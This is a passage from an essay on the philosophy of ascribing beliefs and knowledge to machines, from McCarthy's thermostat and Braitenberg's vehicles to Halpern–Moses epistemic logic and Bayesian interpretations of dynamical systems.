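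The tortoises also appeared to recognise themselves. Each carried a small lamp that was lit only while the steering motor ran. When a tortoise faced a mirror, the lamp's reflection stopped the motor, which put out the lamp. With the reflection gone, the motor restarted and lit the lamp again. As this cycle repeated, the lamp flickered and the tortoise jigged. Walter remarked that such behaviour in an animal might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness. Covering the lamp would be an easy test of this, because the jigging would stop, but an animal should not need a lamp to recognise itself.

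Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, reduced such machines to their simplest form in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments. One vehicle has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each driven by its own motor. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it drives the motor it is wired to. The vehicle turns whenever one wheel is faster than the other:

rate of turning to the left = (speed of right wheel − speed of left wheel) / distance between the wheels

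Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the right of the vehicle. The right sensor receives enough light to drive a wheel at 12 centimetres a second, the left sensor enough for 8, and the wheels are 20 centimetres apart. If each sensor is wired to the wheel on its own side, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle veers left at (12 − 8)/20 = 0.2 radians (about 11°) a second. It turns away from the lamp and slows down as it reaches the dark, and Braitenberg suggested that people would call it a coward.

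If the wires cross, the same light drives the left wheel at 12 and the right wheel at 8. The vehicle now turns right, towards the lamp, at the same 11° a second, and speeds up as the light gets stronger until it hits the lamp. People would call this vehicle aggressive.

Calling one vehicle timid and the other aggressive is informative, because it lets people predict which will hit a lamp placed off to one side. But if the lamp is directly in front of the "timid" vehicle, both of its sensors receive the same light, both wheels speed up equally, and it drives straight into the lamp. An observer could predict this from the wiring diagram, but the word "timid" would lead them to expect the vehicle to turn away.

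Braitenberg argued that it is much easier to invent a machine and see what it does than to watch a machine and work out what is inside, and that observers tend to imagine a more complicated mechanism than the real one. This supports the redundancy objection in cases where the only evidence for a mental state is how the behaviour looks.

### How much the observer supplies

Psychologists have measured how readily people see minds in moving things. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 students a film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a door, and asked them only to write down what happened. One student described the film in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" by the end. The other 33 described living things, birds in two cases and mostly people in the rest.

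Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to interpret the cardboard shapes as people. Of these, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house because it was frightened or needed protection.

The students were wrong to find intentions in the triangles, but they may have been picking up the intentions of the people who moved them. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard pieces a little at a time, and they described its scenes as fights and chases because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. When 44 other students watched the film in reverse, all but two still described human actions, though the questions encouraged this by asking what kind of person each shape was. But their stories varied much more than those of the students who had watched it forwards. One was about a prisoner and his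 executioner, another about a couple quarrelling over a child, and a third about Man, Woman, Evil and Fate.

Much of the later research relies on these few minutes of film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* reports that many researchers were still using the original 75 years later. Other experiments, described in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007), tested a single cue, speed. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner first asked 240 people to rate how fast various animals, plants and objects move and how far each appears to have a mind. The closer a thing's speed was to a human's, the more mind people attributed to it. The animals' brain weights did not predict the ratings.

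A sloth and a hummingbird differ in many ways besides speed, so Morewedge and colleagues also varied speed alone. In one experiment, 63 students watched robots, toy figures and an animation at slow, medium and fast film speeds, and rated them as most conscious, thoughtful and intelligent at roughly human speed. In another, 94 students watched a cartoon blob ooze down a street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, but the people behind it moved at the same speed as the blob, a third of its speed or about three times its speed. Students attributed more of a mind to the blob when the people moved at its speed.

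Nothing about the blob had changed, so the difference in the ratings came entirely from the comparison with its surroundings. The effect was small, accounting for only about 4% of the variation in the ratings, and its statistical significance was borderline. It may not be specific to judgments about minds, either. In *Timescale Halo* (2014), Hernandez, Preston and Hepler found that people walking at a normal speed also got better ratings in general than people walking slowly or fast. Some of the earlier questions, such as how intelligent or competent a target seemed, could have picked up this general approval.

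These experiments give reason to distrust a first impression that something has a mind, but they do not show that such impressions are arbitrary. On a scale from 0 to 115 for having a mind, participants in the survey of familiar things gave humans an average of 108, a Venus flytrap 32 and a rock 6. People use speed as a rough guide to whether something has a mind, so showing a film at a different speed can easily mislead them.

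### Three beliefs for a thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted to replace such impressions with explicit conditions. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he called an ascription legitimate when it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. An ascription can be legitimate without being very useful, because ascriptions are most straightforward for machines we fully understand, where we need them least.

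His example was a thermostat. Set to 20°C, it would work like this:

| Room temperature | What the thermostat believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 19°C or below | The room is too cold | Turns the heat on |
| Between 19°C and 21°C | The room is OK | Leaves the heat as it is |
| 21°C or above | The room is too hot | Turns the heat off |

McCarthy also gave the thermostat one goal, that the room should be OK. He gave it no other beliefs. It has no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on, and it does not believe that it believes anything.

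McCarthy proposed judging a whole scheme of ascriptions at once, so that people could not find beliefs wherever they liked. For each state of the machine, a scheme lists the sentences the machine believes. In a good scheme, the beliefs are consistent and include their obvious consequences. New beliefs should arise sensibly, for instance from observation, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The scheme should also ascribe no more beliefs than are needed to explain the machine's behavior. The best scheme for a stone contains no beliefs, because a stone does nothing that needs them as an explanation. McCarthy thought that cars did not qualify for beliefs either, although they are more complicated than thermostats.

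This is a serious answer to the triviality objection, but the thermostat passes some of the tests too easily. Its beliefs are consistent because it has only one at a time, and it draws no conclusions that could be good or bad.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand one thermostat, and called the benefit of ascribing them modest. But thermostats can measure temperature in different ways, and "it believes the room is too cold" describes what they have in common, which a wiring diagram of one model would not. The benefit grows with the size of the system. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. Each possibility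 gave the plumber a different part to check.

He made the same point about programs. Suppose a computer shared by many users refuses to run somebody's program. It may believe that the user has just had a turn, or that the user's quota is used up. An engineer can test these hypotheses with little knowledge of the code. Even an engineer who had all the code might need a billion times too long to simulate it. The ascription can therefore be useful even when a complete mechanism exists and is available to read. The redundancy objection has to show that people with limited time and information could use the mechanism instead of the ascription, not only that this is possible in principle.

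### What the thermostat would have done

Beliefs explain behaviour partly by implying what would have happened if they had been different. If the thermostat had believed that the room was too hot, it would have turned the heat off. But a belief in this thermostat is only a physical state, such as the bend of a metal strip, and it is unclear what else we are supposed to change when we imagine the strip bent differently, such as whether the room is warmer too.

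McCarthy answered with what he called definition relative to an approximate theory. Suppose that a theory describes some situation by three numbers, x, y and z, and that a fourth, u, depends on them:

u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5

If x, y and z are all 1, then u is 3, and under the theory u would be 5 if x were 2. This follows because the theory treats x, y and z as separate, so we can change one and leave the others alone. In the world, changing x might also change y, and the answer might be different. McCarthy held that concepts such as deliberate action have a definite meaning only within a theory of this kind, and may seem to vanish if we look for them in a complete physical description.

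McCarthy's example of two skiing instructors suggests that a claim can be right or wrong even when its concepts belong to the observer's theory. This would answer a critic who takes the concept's place in that theory as an admission of projection. One instructor says that a pupil would not have fallen if he had bent his knees, and the other blames the way he distributed his weight. They watch a film of the fall and agree that it was the knees. "Bent his knees when he made that turn" belongs to a theory of skiing that no physicist needs, yet the film settled the question, and it could have gone the other way. A thermostat theorist can likewise be wrong about a particular thermostat, as a geologist can be wrong about a rock's weight.

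The content objection is harder for McCarthy to answer, and he conceded much of it. He wrote that we need not say the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence is "a part of our language, not its". An English speaker could describe the thermostat's beliefs in French if that were convenient. The ascription is therefore de re at best, meaning that the belief is about the room's temperature even though the thermostat has no way of thinking about rooms.

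Even that may be too generous. Daniel Dennett pointed out in *True Believers* (1981) that the same control mechanism, connected to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about rooms or cold. McCarthy hoped that two very different schemes would rarely fit equally well, just as a long coded message rarely has two sensible solutions. But the thermostat is so simple that many schemes may fit it, as a very short message can have many solutions.

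### In the eye of the beholder

The philosopher John Searle used McCarthy's thermostat as an example of what was wrong with artificial intelligence. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that the difference between things with minds and things without them must be intrinsic to the things. If it depended on the beholder, anyone could treat hurricanes as mental and people as non-mental. Searle later called properties that depend on the beholder observer-relative. Being money is a standard example, since a banknote is money only because people treat it as money, whereas its weight is intrinsic.

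Searle distinguished real beliefs, which are intrinsic, from the observer-relative beliefs people ascribe to a thermostat. He thought people talk about tools as if they had beliefs because tools extend their own purposes. On his view, "The door knows when to open" is a harmless metaphor that doesn't show that doors know anything. He asked readers to consider what it would take for a "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He argued that if the thermostat had such beliefs, a liver might too, and a science of the mind could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers.

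Searle's main argument was the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols, producing answers that look like a native speaker's. The person still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is never sufficient by itself for understanding. He held that any meaning in a computer's symbols is in the minds of its programmers and users.

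McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that the person and the process the person carries out are different things, like Mr. Hyde and Dr. Jekyll sharing one body. The process might understand Chinese, if it met certain other conditions, even though the person did not. He also denied that he saw beliefs in all machinery, excluding telephones, light switches and calculators. He said that ascribing belief is useful only where it is the best way to express what somebody knows about a system. A child told that holding a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot" has learned something true and useful. Jennings had defended talk of an *Amoeba*'s hunger on similar grounds.

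McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if we only had to count sets with no members or one, but a system without 0 and 1 would be worse. Likewise, a theory of belief should cover the simplest cases. The comparison is a good one, but it can also be used against him. Zero belongs in the number system because the general laws of arithmetic hold for it, but some general truths about beliefs, such as that they combine to yield new ones, have nothing to apply to in a thermostat. The thermostat may belong in the theory as a limiting case, but such a case can have very little in common with ordinary beliefs.

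The candle also raises the question of error. If the thermostat believes that the room is too hot, it is wrong, but if it believes only that the air around it is too hot, it is right. It behaves the same way in either case. We say that it is wrong about the room because somebody installed it to control the room, so the standard comes from people. Dretske's bacteria are a better example of error, since natural selection gave their magnets a function without anyone's help.

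Searle is therefore right about the thermostat in one respect, but his standard for real belief is too demanding. A rat's beliefs are presumably neither dogmatic nor superstitious in his sense, and he did not deny that animals have intentional states. He also gave experimenters little help in testing for the intrinsic property. He said only that it depends on causal powers like those of the brain, and that it is an empirical question which other materials have those powers.

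McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy, that an ascription must express the same information about a machine as about a person, may be more damaging to his case. "Ann believes the room is too cold" lets us predict that she may put on a jumper, close a window, complain, or agree that it is not too hot, whereas "The thermostat believes the room is too cold" gives us information only about a switch. The two sentences share only a small part of their information, and it would be more accurate to ascribe just that part to the thermostat.

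### Patterns and lost socks

Dennett took a position between Searle's and the claim that beliefs are a convenient fiction. To take the intentional stance towards something, an observer works out what it ought to believe, given what it can detect, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. The alternatives are the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as designed. Most people use the design stance to predict what an alarm clock will do, without knowing what is inside it.

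Dennett had to explain why successful prediction should make the beliefs real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he answered that the stance picks out patterns that exist, and that anyone who ignored them would miss something. He used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of them are. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid. A certain group of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but the pattern occurs whether or not anyone observes it. On an otherwise empty grid of 100 by 100 cells, computing those four steps means checking 40,000 cells, but someone who knows that the glider moves one square can predict the result immediately.

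McCarthy had used the same game to argue for ascribing beliefs. He imagined that robots made of Life cells could know the physics of their world completely but could not simulate their rivals faster than the rivals moved. He thought a robot would therefore have to predict its rivals by ascribing beliefs and purposes to them.

Dennett also uses usefulness to decide what counts as real. An object's centre of gravity is an abstract point, but physicists need it to predict how things fall. Dennett contrasted it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is also well defined but of no use to anyone. A belief is supposed to resemble the centre of gravity. By this standard, "the vehicle is aggressive" describes a real pattern in the crossed vehicle's movements, but one sentence about the wires describes it better and also predicts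 the head-on case correctly.

The main objection is that patterns are too easy to find for their presence to make beliefs real. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, called the notion of a pattern too weak and indeterminate to do this, and complained that Dennett systematically avoided saying how the pattern of beliefs relates to what happens physically. Two quite different sets of beliefs might predict a system's behaviour equally well. Dennett accepted this, and held that no deeper fact would then determine which set was the real one.

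That seems right for a thermostat, since there is nothing else in it to find, but it is less convincing for a system with a complicated interior. McCarthy thought that Dennett had credited the chess programs of the 1970s with too much. They had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and none of them could represent the thought that Black had a weak pawn worth attacking. An onlooker might still have explained a good move by that thought. The designers knew that the programs could not store such a thought, a fact about the programs that a few well-predicted moves would not have revealed. A pattern in behaviour is a reason to look inside the system for something that corresponds to it, and what is inside can count against ascribing the belief.

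### A routine called UNDERSTAND

Designers can fool themselves as well, as the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned three years before McCarthy's paper. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he mocked the habit of giving parts of a program names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. The program would run the same way under any other names, so these names express only what the programmer hopes the routines do.

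*Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints a passage in which McDermott writes that a programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He proposed calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine, who summarises McDermott's paper, notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed.

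Here the person who knows the mechanism best is the one projecting, so knowing the mechanism does not prevent projection. This also weakens one of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program. He argued that the beliefs we ascribe will probably be close to the structure its designer had in mind, which makes mistakes easier to find, but the program may lack that structure. McCarthy saw part of the danger, and wrote that it would be embarrassing if an entirely different set of beliefs met his criteria as well as the ones a programmer had built in.

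If the thermostat's three states were renamed A, B and C, someone watching it in a house would soon find that A occurs when the air near it is cold and that A turns on the heat. Part of the meaning of "too cold" can therefore be recovered without the label. "Room" is harder to recover, because the thermostat also responds to a nearby candle. Whatever an investigator can recover from the states' causes and effects alone belongs to the machine, and the observer supplied the rest by naming the states.

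In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) finds wishful mnemonics throughout later research, for example in claims that IBM's question-answering program Watson could "read". She grants that the engineers may mean such words as shorthand, but argues that shorthand can shape how even experts think about their systems. She adds that researchers name tests in the same way, after the skills they hope to measure. A program can then do well on a test of "reading comprehension" without comprehending what it reads.

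Avoiding mental words altogether is difficult, and not always an improvement. *AnthroScore* (2024), which measures anthropomorphism in research papers, points out that "learn" is a standard term in machine learning, and that language models often work best when users address them as if they could think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". The replacement is safer, but it is also true of a program that guessed correctly or copied the answer from the question. It doesn't distinguish that program from one that gives the right answer however the question is worded and uses it to solve other problems. McDermott's rule allows for this distinction, because a routine called G0034 can still be given a more descriptive name if what it does justifies one.

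## Definitions that let an observer say what a machine knows

McDermott complained that programmers named routines UNDERSTAND without saying what would make the name accurate. Several computer scientists, however, defined "knows" precisely enough that anyone with a full description of a machine and its surroundings can calculate what the machine knows.

Engineers who design computer networks already used the word "know" informally. They would say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that its data packet has arrived, so it can delete its copy. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) pointed out that formal proofs about networks left out such talk, and they gave the word a precise meaning.

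### What a processor cannot tell apart

A processor's local state is whatever it has stored at a given moment. A global state covers the whole system, including the other processors and any relevant facts about the surroundings. Halpern and Moses start from all the ways the system could run, which fix the possible global states. In the version of their definition based on local states, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible global state where the processor has the same local state as it does now.

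Suppose a device stores one reading from a temperature sensor, which is "low" only when the room is cold and "high" only when the room is warm. The room is then cold in every possible state in which the device reads "low", so the device knows that the room is cold when it has that reading.

Now suppose that a loose wire can make the sensor read "low" in a warm room:

| Reading | Room | Possible without the loose wire? | Possible with it? |
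|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Cold | Yes | Yes |
| Low | Warm | No | Yes |
| High | Warm | Yes | Yes |

The device could now read "low" in a warm room, so it no longer knows that the room is cold when it reads "low". It loses this knowledge even if the room is cold, the wire has never slipped and the stored reading is unchanged. It still knows that the room is warm when it reads "high".

What the device knows therefore depends on which states an observer decides to count as possible. It knows very little if those states include ice cubes on the sensor. But if the observer counts only what actually happens, the device knows far too much. For example, if the owner happens to be out every time the reading is "low", the device knows from a "low" reading that the owner is out.

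This gives the objection from projection some support, but less than it may seem. Once the observer has fixed the possible states, the question of what the device knows has a right answer. An engineer who omits from those states loose wires that do slip has made a mistake about the device. Nothing about the device determines how remote a possibility must be before we can ignore it, but the same is true of people. We normally say that someone who has read a working thermometer knows it is cold, although thermometers sometimes break.

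The observer also chooses what the processor can use to tell states apart, which Halpern and Moses call its view. If the view is the local state, a device that has overwritten yesterday's reading counts as having forgotten it, but if the view is the complete history of what the processor has received and sent, it counts as never forgetting anything. They say that there is "no unique 'correct' answer" to what it means for a processor to know a fact, and that the choice should depend on the application. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, likewise found that the properties of this kind of knowledge depend "crucially, and in subtle ways" on what one assumes about the system.

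### Two generals and a messenger

A well-known puzzle shows why the definition is useful. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win only if they attack together, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends General B a message proposing to attack at dawn. When it arrives, B knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows. B sends back an acknowledgement. If that arrives, A knows that B knows, but B does not know that A knows this. Each message that arrives adds only one more level of knowledge.

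Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, meaning that both generals know of the attack, both know that both know, and so on without end. They also proved that common knowledge can never arise from messages that may get lost, so the generals never attack, even if every message arrives.

A supporter of the redundancy objection could say that we don't need the word "knows", because other computer scientists had already proved without it that the generals cannot coordinate. But the theorem about common knowledge also covers many other problems, and it explains why another acknowledgement never helps, which a list of the messages sent on a particular night would not explain.

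### Knowing everything that follows

Under this definition, a processor that knows one fact also knows everything that follows from it, because whatever follows is true in every state where the fact is true. Philosophers call this strange consequence logical omniscience. A device that stores the number 8,051 knows that the number is 83 times 97, even if it has no circuit for multiplying or dividing. Every processor also knows every theorem of mathematics, since theorems are true in all possible states.

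Under such a definition, processors also have implausibly good introspection. When the device with the loose wire reads "low", it does not know that the room is cold. This is true in every state with that reading, so the device knows that it does not know whether the room is cold.

Halpern and Moses accept that their definition ascribes knowledge to a processor even if the processor is not "aware" of it and has done no computation to get it. The definition suits proofs of impossibility like the one about the generals, because a processor that cannot do something even with all this knowledge cannot do it with less. It is badly suited to other purposes, since an eavesdropper who has a coded message and the public key used to encode it would already know the original message, provided that only one message fits. Halpern and Moses concede that a definition of knowledge often has to take computing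 power into account to match what a processor can do.

The triviality objection is more serious. Suppose a stone on a wall is warm at dusk only if the day was sunny. Its temperature is its local state, so by this definition a warm stone knows that the day was sunny. The definition fails the check against a null model, and it cannot show that a sensor has any knowledge that a stone lacks. It also leaves no room for error. When the loose wire produces a "low" reading in a warm room, the device counts as not knowing that the room is warm, rather than as being wrong about it.

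To prove stronger results about which states of knowledge processors cannot reach, Halpern and Moses also describe a broader scheme that allows false beliefs. An observer assigns each processor a list of statements that it "believes", and the list must depend only on the processor's history. Halpern and Moses count these beliefs as knowledge only if none of them is ever false. The scheme is a weak account of belief, because an observer could satisfy it by deciding that every processor always believes the same false statement.

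### Knowledge as whatever predicts the action

We can avoid ascribing knowledge to a stone if we define knowledge by what a system does with it. Newell (1980) gave such a definition in *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as its circuits, logic and programs. Newell proposed a level above the program, at which the system is an agent with a body, goals and knowledge. A single law governs the agent's behaviour: if it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell defined knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from this law.

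This resembles the intentional stance, but Newell held more firmly that levels are "not just a point of view". We can describe any object by its mass and ignore the rest, but most circuits do not behave in the way that a description in terms of logic requires. The claim that a system has a knowledge level is therefore scientific, and Newell said it could turn out to be "dead wrong".

Some of the ascriptions Newell had in mind can be refuted. A programmer may say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions. Newell took this to mean that, with the same program and data, no amount of further processing would produce the move that avoids the draw. If the program found the move when given another hour, the programmer would have been wrong.

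Newell also thought that no structure inside an agent is itself the agent's knowledge. A stored chess position is finite, but it can be used to answer an unlimited number of questions, such as whether the queen can take the pawn and whether it still could if the bishop moved. Someone who doesn't know how the program works cannot say in advance which answers it will reach. So by Newell's rule, ascribing the knowledge in a structure means ascribing "whatever the observer can know" from it.

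This rule seems to concede a good deal to the critics, because a grandmaster can see more in a position than a beginner can, and would ascribe more knowledge to the same program. Newell answered that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It works well for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms, but poorly for predicting what they will deduce from unfamiliar axioms in a few minutes. Where it fails, we have to look at how the program searches. That answer is reasonable as long as we do look, because until then the grandmaster's description of the program partly describes what the grandmaster can see.

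An observer who knows everything an agent knows may also be unable to predict its action at the knowledge level. In a story Newell borrowed, a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a rival, and she has to signal to her lover which one to open. Her knowledge and goals do not determine which door she will choose.

### Robot, designer or observer

Halpern and Moses got the idea for definitions of this kind from Cynthia Dwork and Stanley Rosenschein, who each suggested it. Rosenschein worked on robots and used the idea to design machines. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) objected to the usual view that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence expressing it, or can derive one from other stored sentences. Rosenschein instead analysed knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment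 over time. In this analysis, the person analysing the machine supplies the sentences that express what it knows, and the machine need not store them.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to stop before it hits a wall. The designer specifies that a certain wire should carry a current only when a wall is within a metre, and that the robot should brake whenever the wire carries a current. The finished circuit contains no sentence about walls, but if the specification holds, then whenever the wire is live, the robot knows, in this sense, that a wall is near. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, noted that knowledge defined in this way can obey the standard logic of knowledge, with the strange consequences described above, without the machine storing any formulas.

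Is the knowledge then in the robot at all? Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, asked whether it belongs to the robot, its designer or an observer, and found four answers in the robotics of the time:

- Most researchers put it in the robot's memory, as a stored map or a set of rules.
- Rosenschein put it in the designer's specification.
- Philip Agre, who built a program that played a video game, put it in the relation between the program and what it was doing. The program had no map of the game. It kept track of things by their role at that moment, such as the ice cube it had just kicked.
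- The artist Harold Cohen's work suggested that the observer supplies it. Cohen's program AARON drew people standing in gardens. Viewers saw depth in the drawings, but the program was following flat rules such as "find enough space".

The drawing program AARON is a good example of projection. A viewer who says that the program knows one figure is standing behind another may be describing only the picture. We could test the claim by asking the program to draw the same scene from the side. It could do this if it knew how the figures were arranged in depth, but not if it only fitted shapes into empty space.

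Clancey's criticism of Rosenschein is less convincing. Clancey argued that turning a specification into a circuit does not make it objective, because the specification is written in language that its designer may later read differently. The designer did choose to talk about walls and could have talked about obstacles, but how anyone reads the specification does not affect whether the wire is ever live when no wall is within a metre.

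In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989), Clancey went further and argued that knowledge is something an observer ascribes to explain how an agent and its environment interact, not a substance that anyone can store. Clancey compared knowledge with tennis elbow, which we cannot explain by studying the arm alone because it results from a long history of hitting balls. Clancey also quoted Newell's remark that no physical structure is the knowledge, but did not quote Newell's claim that levels are more than a point of view.

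The comparison with tennis elbow is good, but it counts against part of Clancey's conclusion. Tennis elbow depends on something outside the arm, yet a patient has it whether or not a doctor is looking. Clancey treats whatever is not inside the agent as relative to the observer, but the relation between Rosenschein's wire and the wall is neither inside the robot nor in the observer.

### Looking for knowledge in the physics

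In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on an online forum for AI safety research, Flint (2021) tried to define what it means for knowledge to build up in a region of a closed physical system, using physics alone and without reference to an observer. Flint wanted such a definition partly so that people could find out what an AI system knows without having to trust what it tells them. Flint tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

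The simplest definition is resemblance, meaning that a machine knows about a thing if something inside it looks like that thing. As a ship's crew charts a coast, the lines on the paper gradually come to look like the coastline. But the crew could store the same chart as a computer file, and nothing in the computer's memory would look like a coast.

Mutual information avoids this problem. It measures how much we learn about one thing from the state of another, whatever the two look like. Suppose the room in the earlier example is cold half the time. A perfect sensor then carries one bit of information about it, enough to settle one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the loose wire produces a false "low" 1% of the time when the room is warm, the figure falls only to about 0.96 bits. This small drop seems more sensible than the result of Halpern and Moses's definition, under which the same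 fault means that a "low" reading no longer counts as knowledge at all. But mutual information is almost everywhere. Light from the Earth leaves minute traces on a rock in orbit, so the rock constantly gains information about human affairs.

Flint next counted only information in systems with a digital layer, such as a computer's zeros and ones, whose changes we can predict without knowing the underlying physical details. By this definition, a computer that merely stores everything its camera records knows more than a person who understands what they see but forgets most of it.

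The fourth definition, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), brings in action, as Newell had. Flint proposed measuring a system's knowledge by how much worse it performs when we "kidnap" it by freezing the world and changing its surroundings. Flint imagined a go-kart whose computer watches the track and plans each turn. If we swapped in a left turn as it entered a right turn, it would do worse than if it had approached the left turn normally, because it would already have planned to go right. A simpler go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall would do no worse after the swap. Adding a hard drive to the simpler one to record everything would not change that, so this test handles the case that the previous definition could not.

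Flint's counterexample is the ship again. If it sinks before anyone uses the chart, no action ever depends on the chart, yet it would be strange to say that the crew had recorded no knowledge of the coast.

The test also seems too broad in other cases. A go-kart might go round a clockwise track for so long that its steering rod bends to the right. If it were then moved to an anticlockwise track, it would do worse than if it had always driven there and its rod had bent to the left. By the kidnapping test, the go-kart has accumulated knowledge of the track, even though it has only a bent rod.

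Charlie Steiner replied to Flint that we count the sunken chart as knowledge because we expect the world to contain people who can read charts. To predict whether we would say an object holds knowledge, we would have to model its possible readers as well as its atoms. On this view, knowledge depends on an interpretive frame, meaning a reader and a way of reading, so no definition that mentions only the object will match how we use the word.

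Steiner is probably right about how we use the word, but that doesn't mean any object holds whatever knowledge we like. Flint asked what makes an artifact inscribed with instructions for building advanced technology so different from an ordinary rock. A plausible answer is that the artifact's reader has to supply much less. Similarly, a sailor who knows a few conventions can use a chart at once, but recovering human history from the traces of light on a rock would require an enormous apparatus to do nearly all the interpreting. This difference is one of degree, but it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

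### Machines as Bayesian reasoners

Another approach keeps the interpretive frame but limits what it may contain. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, asked when we can consistently treat the states of a physical system as beliefs. They allow beliefs to come in degrees, as probabilities, and require them to change by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a hypothesis = old belief × chance of the input if the hypothesis is true / overall chance of the input

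An interpretation of a machine has two parts. The first assigns beliefs to each of the machine's states. The second is a model of the world that we credit to the machine, which specifies how likely each input is under each hypothesis. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, updating the old state's beliefs on that input by Bayes' rule gives the new state's beliefs.

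One example is a machine that receives a stream of +1s and −1s and stores only the running total. We can read it as inferring which of two coins is producing the inputs. The plus coin gives +1 three times in four, and the minus coin gives it one time in four. On this reading, the machine believes the two coins are equally likely when the total is 0. If the next input is +1, Bayes' rule raises its belief in the plus coin to 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 75%, so that must be its belief at a total of 1. At a total of k, its belief in the plus coin is 3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ).

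Consistency rules out many other readings. With the same two coins, nobody can say that the machine's belief is 75% at a total of 1 and 80% at a total of 2, because Bayes' rule requires 90% at 2. So the observer cannot assign beliefs at will, as in Halpern and Moses's broader scheme. But we can start again with more lopsided coins, one giving +1 nine times in ten and the other one time in ten:

| Running total | Belief in the plus coin (75% and 25% coins) | Belief in the plus coin (90% and 10% coins) |
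|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 99.9% |

Both readings are consistent, and so is one for every other pair of coins that mirror each other in this way, so this machine has infinitely many sets of beliefs. The hypotheses could also be about a cold room and a warm room, with a noisy sensor that gives +1 three times in four in the cold and one time in four in the warm. The numbers would be the same, so the content objection applies in full. Two very different schemes will often fit a machine this simple equally well, though McCarthy hoped that such cases would be rare.

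A machine that stores more can still be read in more than one way. Virgo and colleagues describe another machine that counts the +1s and the −1s separately. We can read it as estimating the bias of a single coin that might have any bias. But the two counts also determine the running total, so the two-coin reading fits as well. After three +1s and one −1, the machine gives the next +1 a chance of 67% on the first reading, if it started with all biases equally likely, and 70% on the second. We can't tell from how the machine works which of these it expects.

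Some machines have only trivial readings, in which every state goes with the same beliefs. Suppose that a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other on any input. Bayes' rule allows only one new belief after a given input, so every state the machine might move to, which here is every state it has, must share that belief. The probabilities of the moves make no difference. Taken strictly, this would leave real computers with only trivial readings, since a stray voltage could in principle flip any bit in a memory chip. Similarly, in the earlier example, the mere possibility that a loose wire might slip was enough to rule out the device's knowledge. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar equations exist for approximate reasoning, which would presumably be less strict.

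In another respect, their rule is too permissive. If a reading makes the machine certain that some input will not come, Bayes' rule does not determine what the machine should believe if that input comes anyway, so any new belief is allowed. This allows some odd readings. For example, every input changes the running total from even to odd or from odd to even, so we can say that the machine is certain of a +1 whenever the total is even and certain of a −1 whenever it is odd. That reading is consistent because the machine supposedly considers any input that would contradict it impossible. Virgo and colleagues mention that stricter versions of the rule could deal with such inputs.

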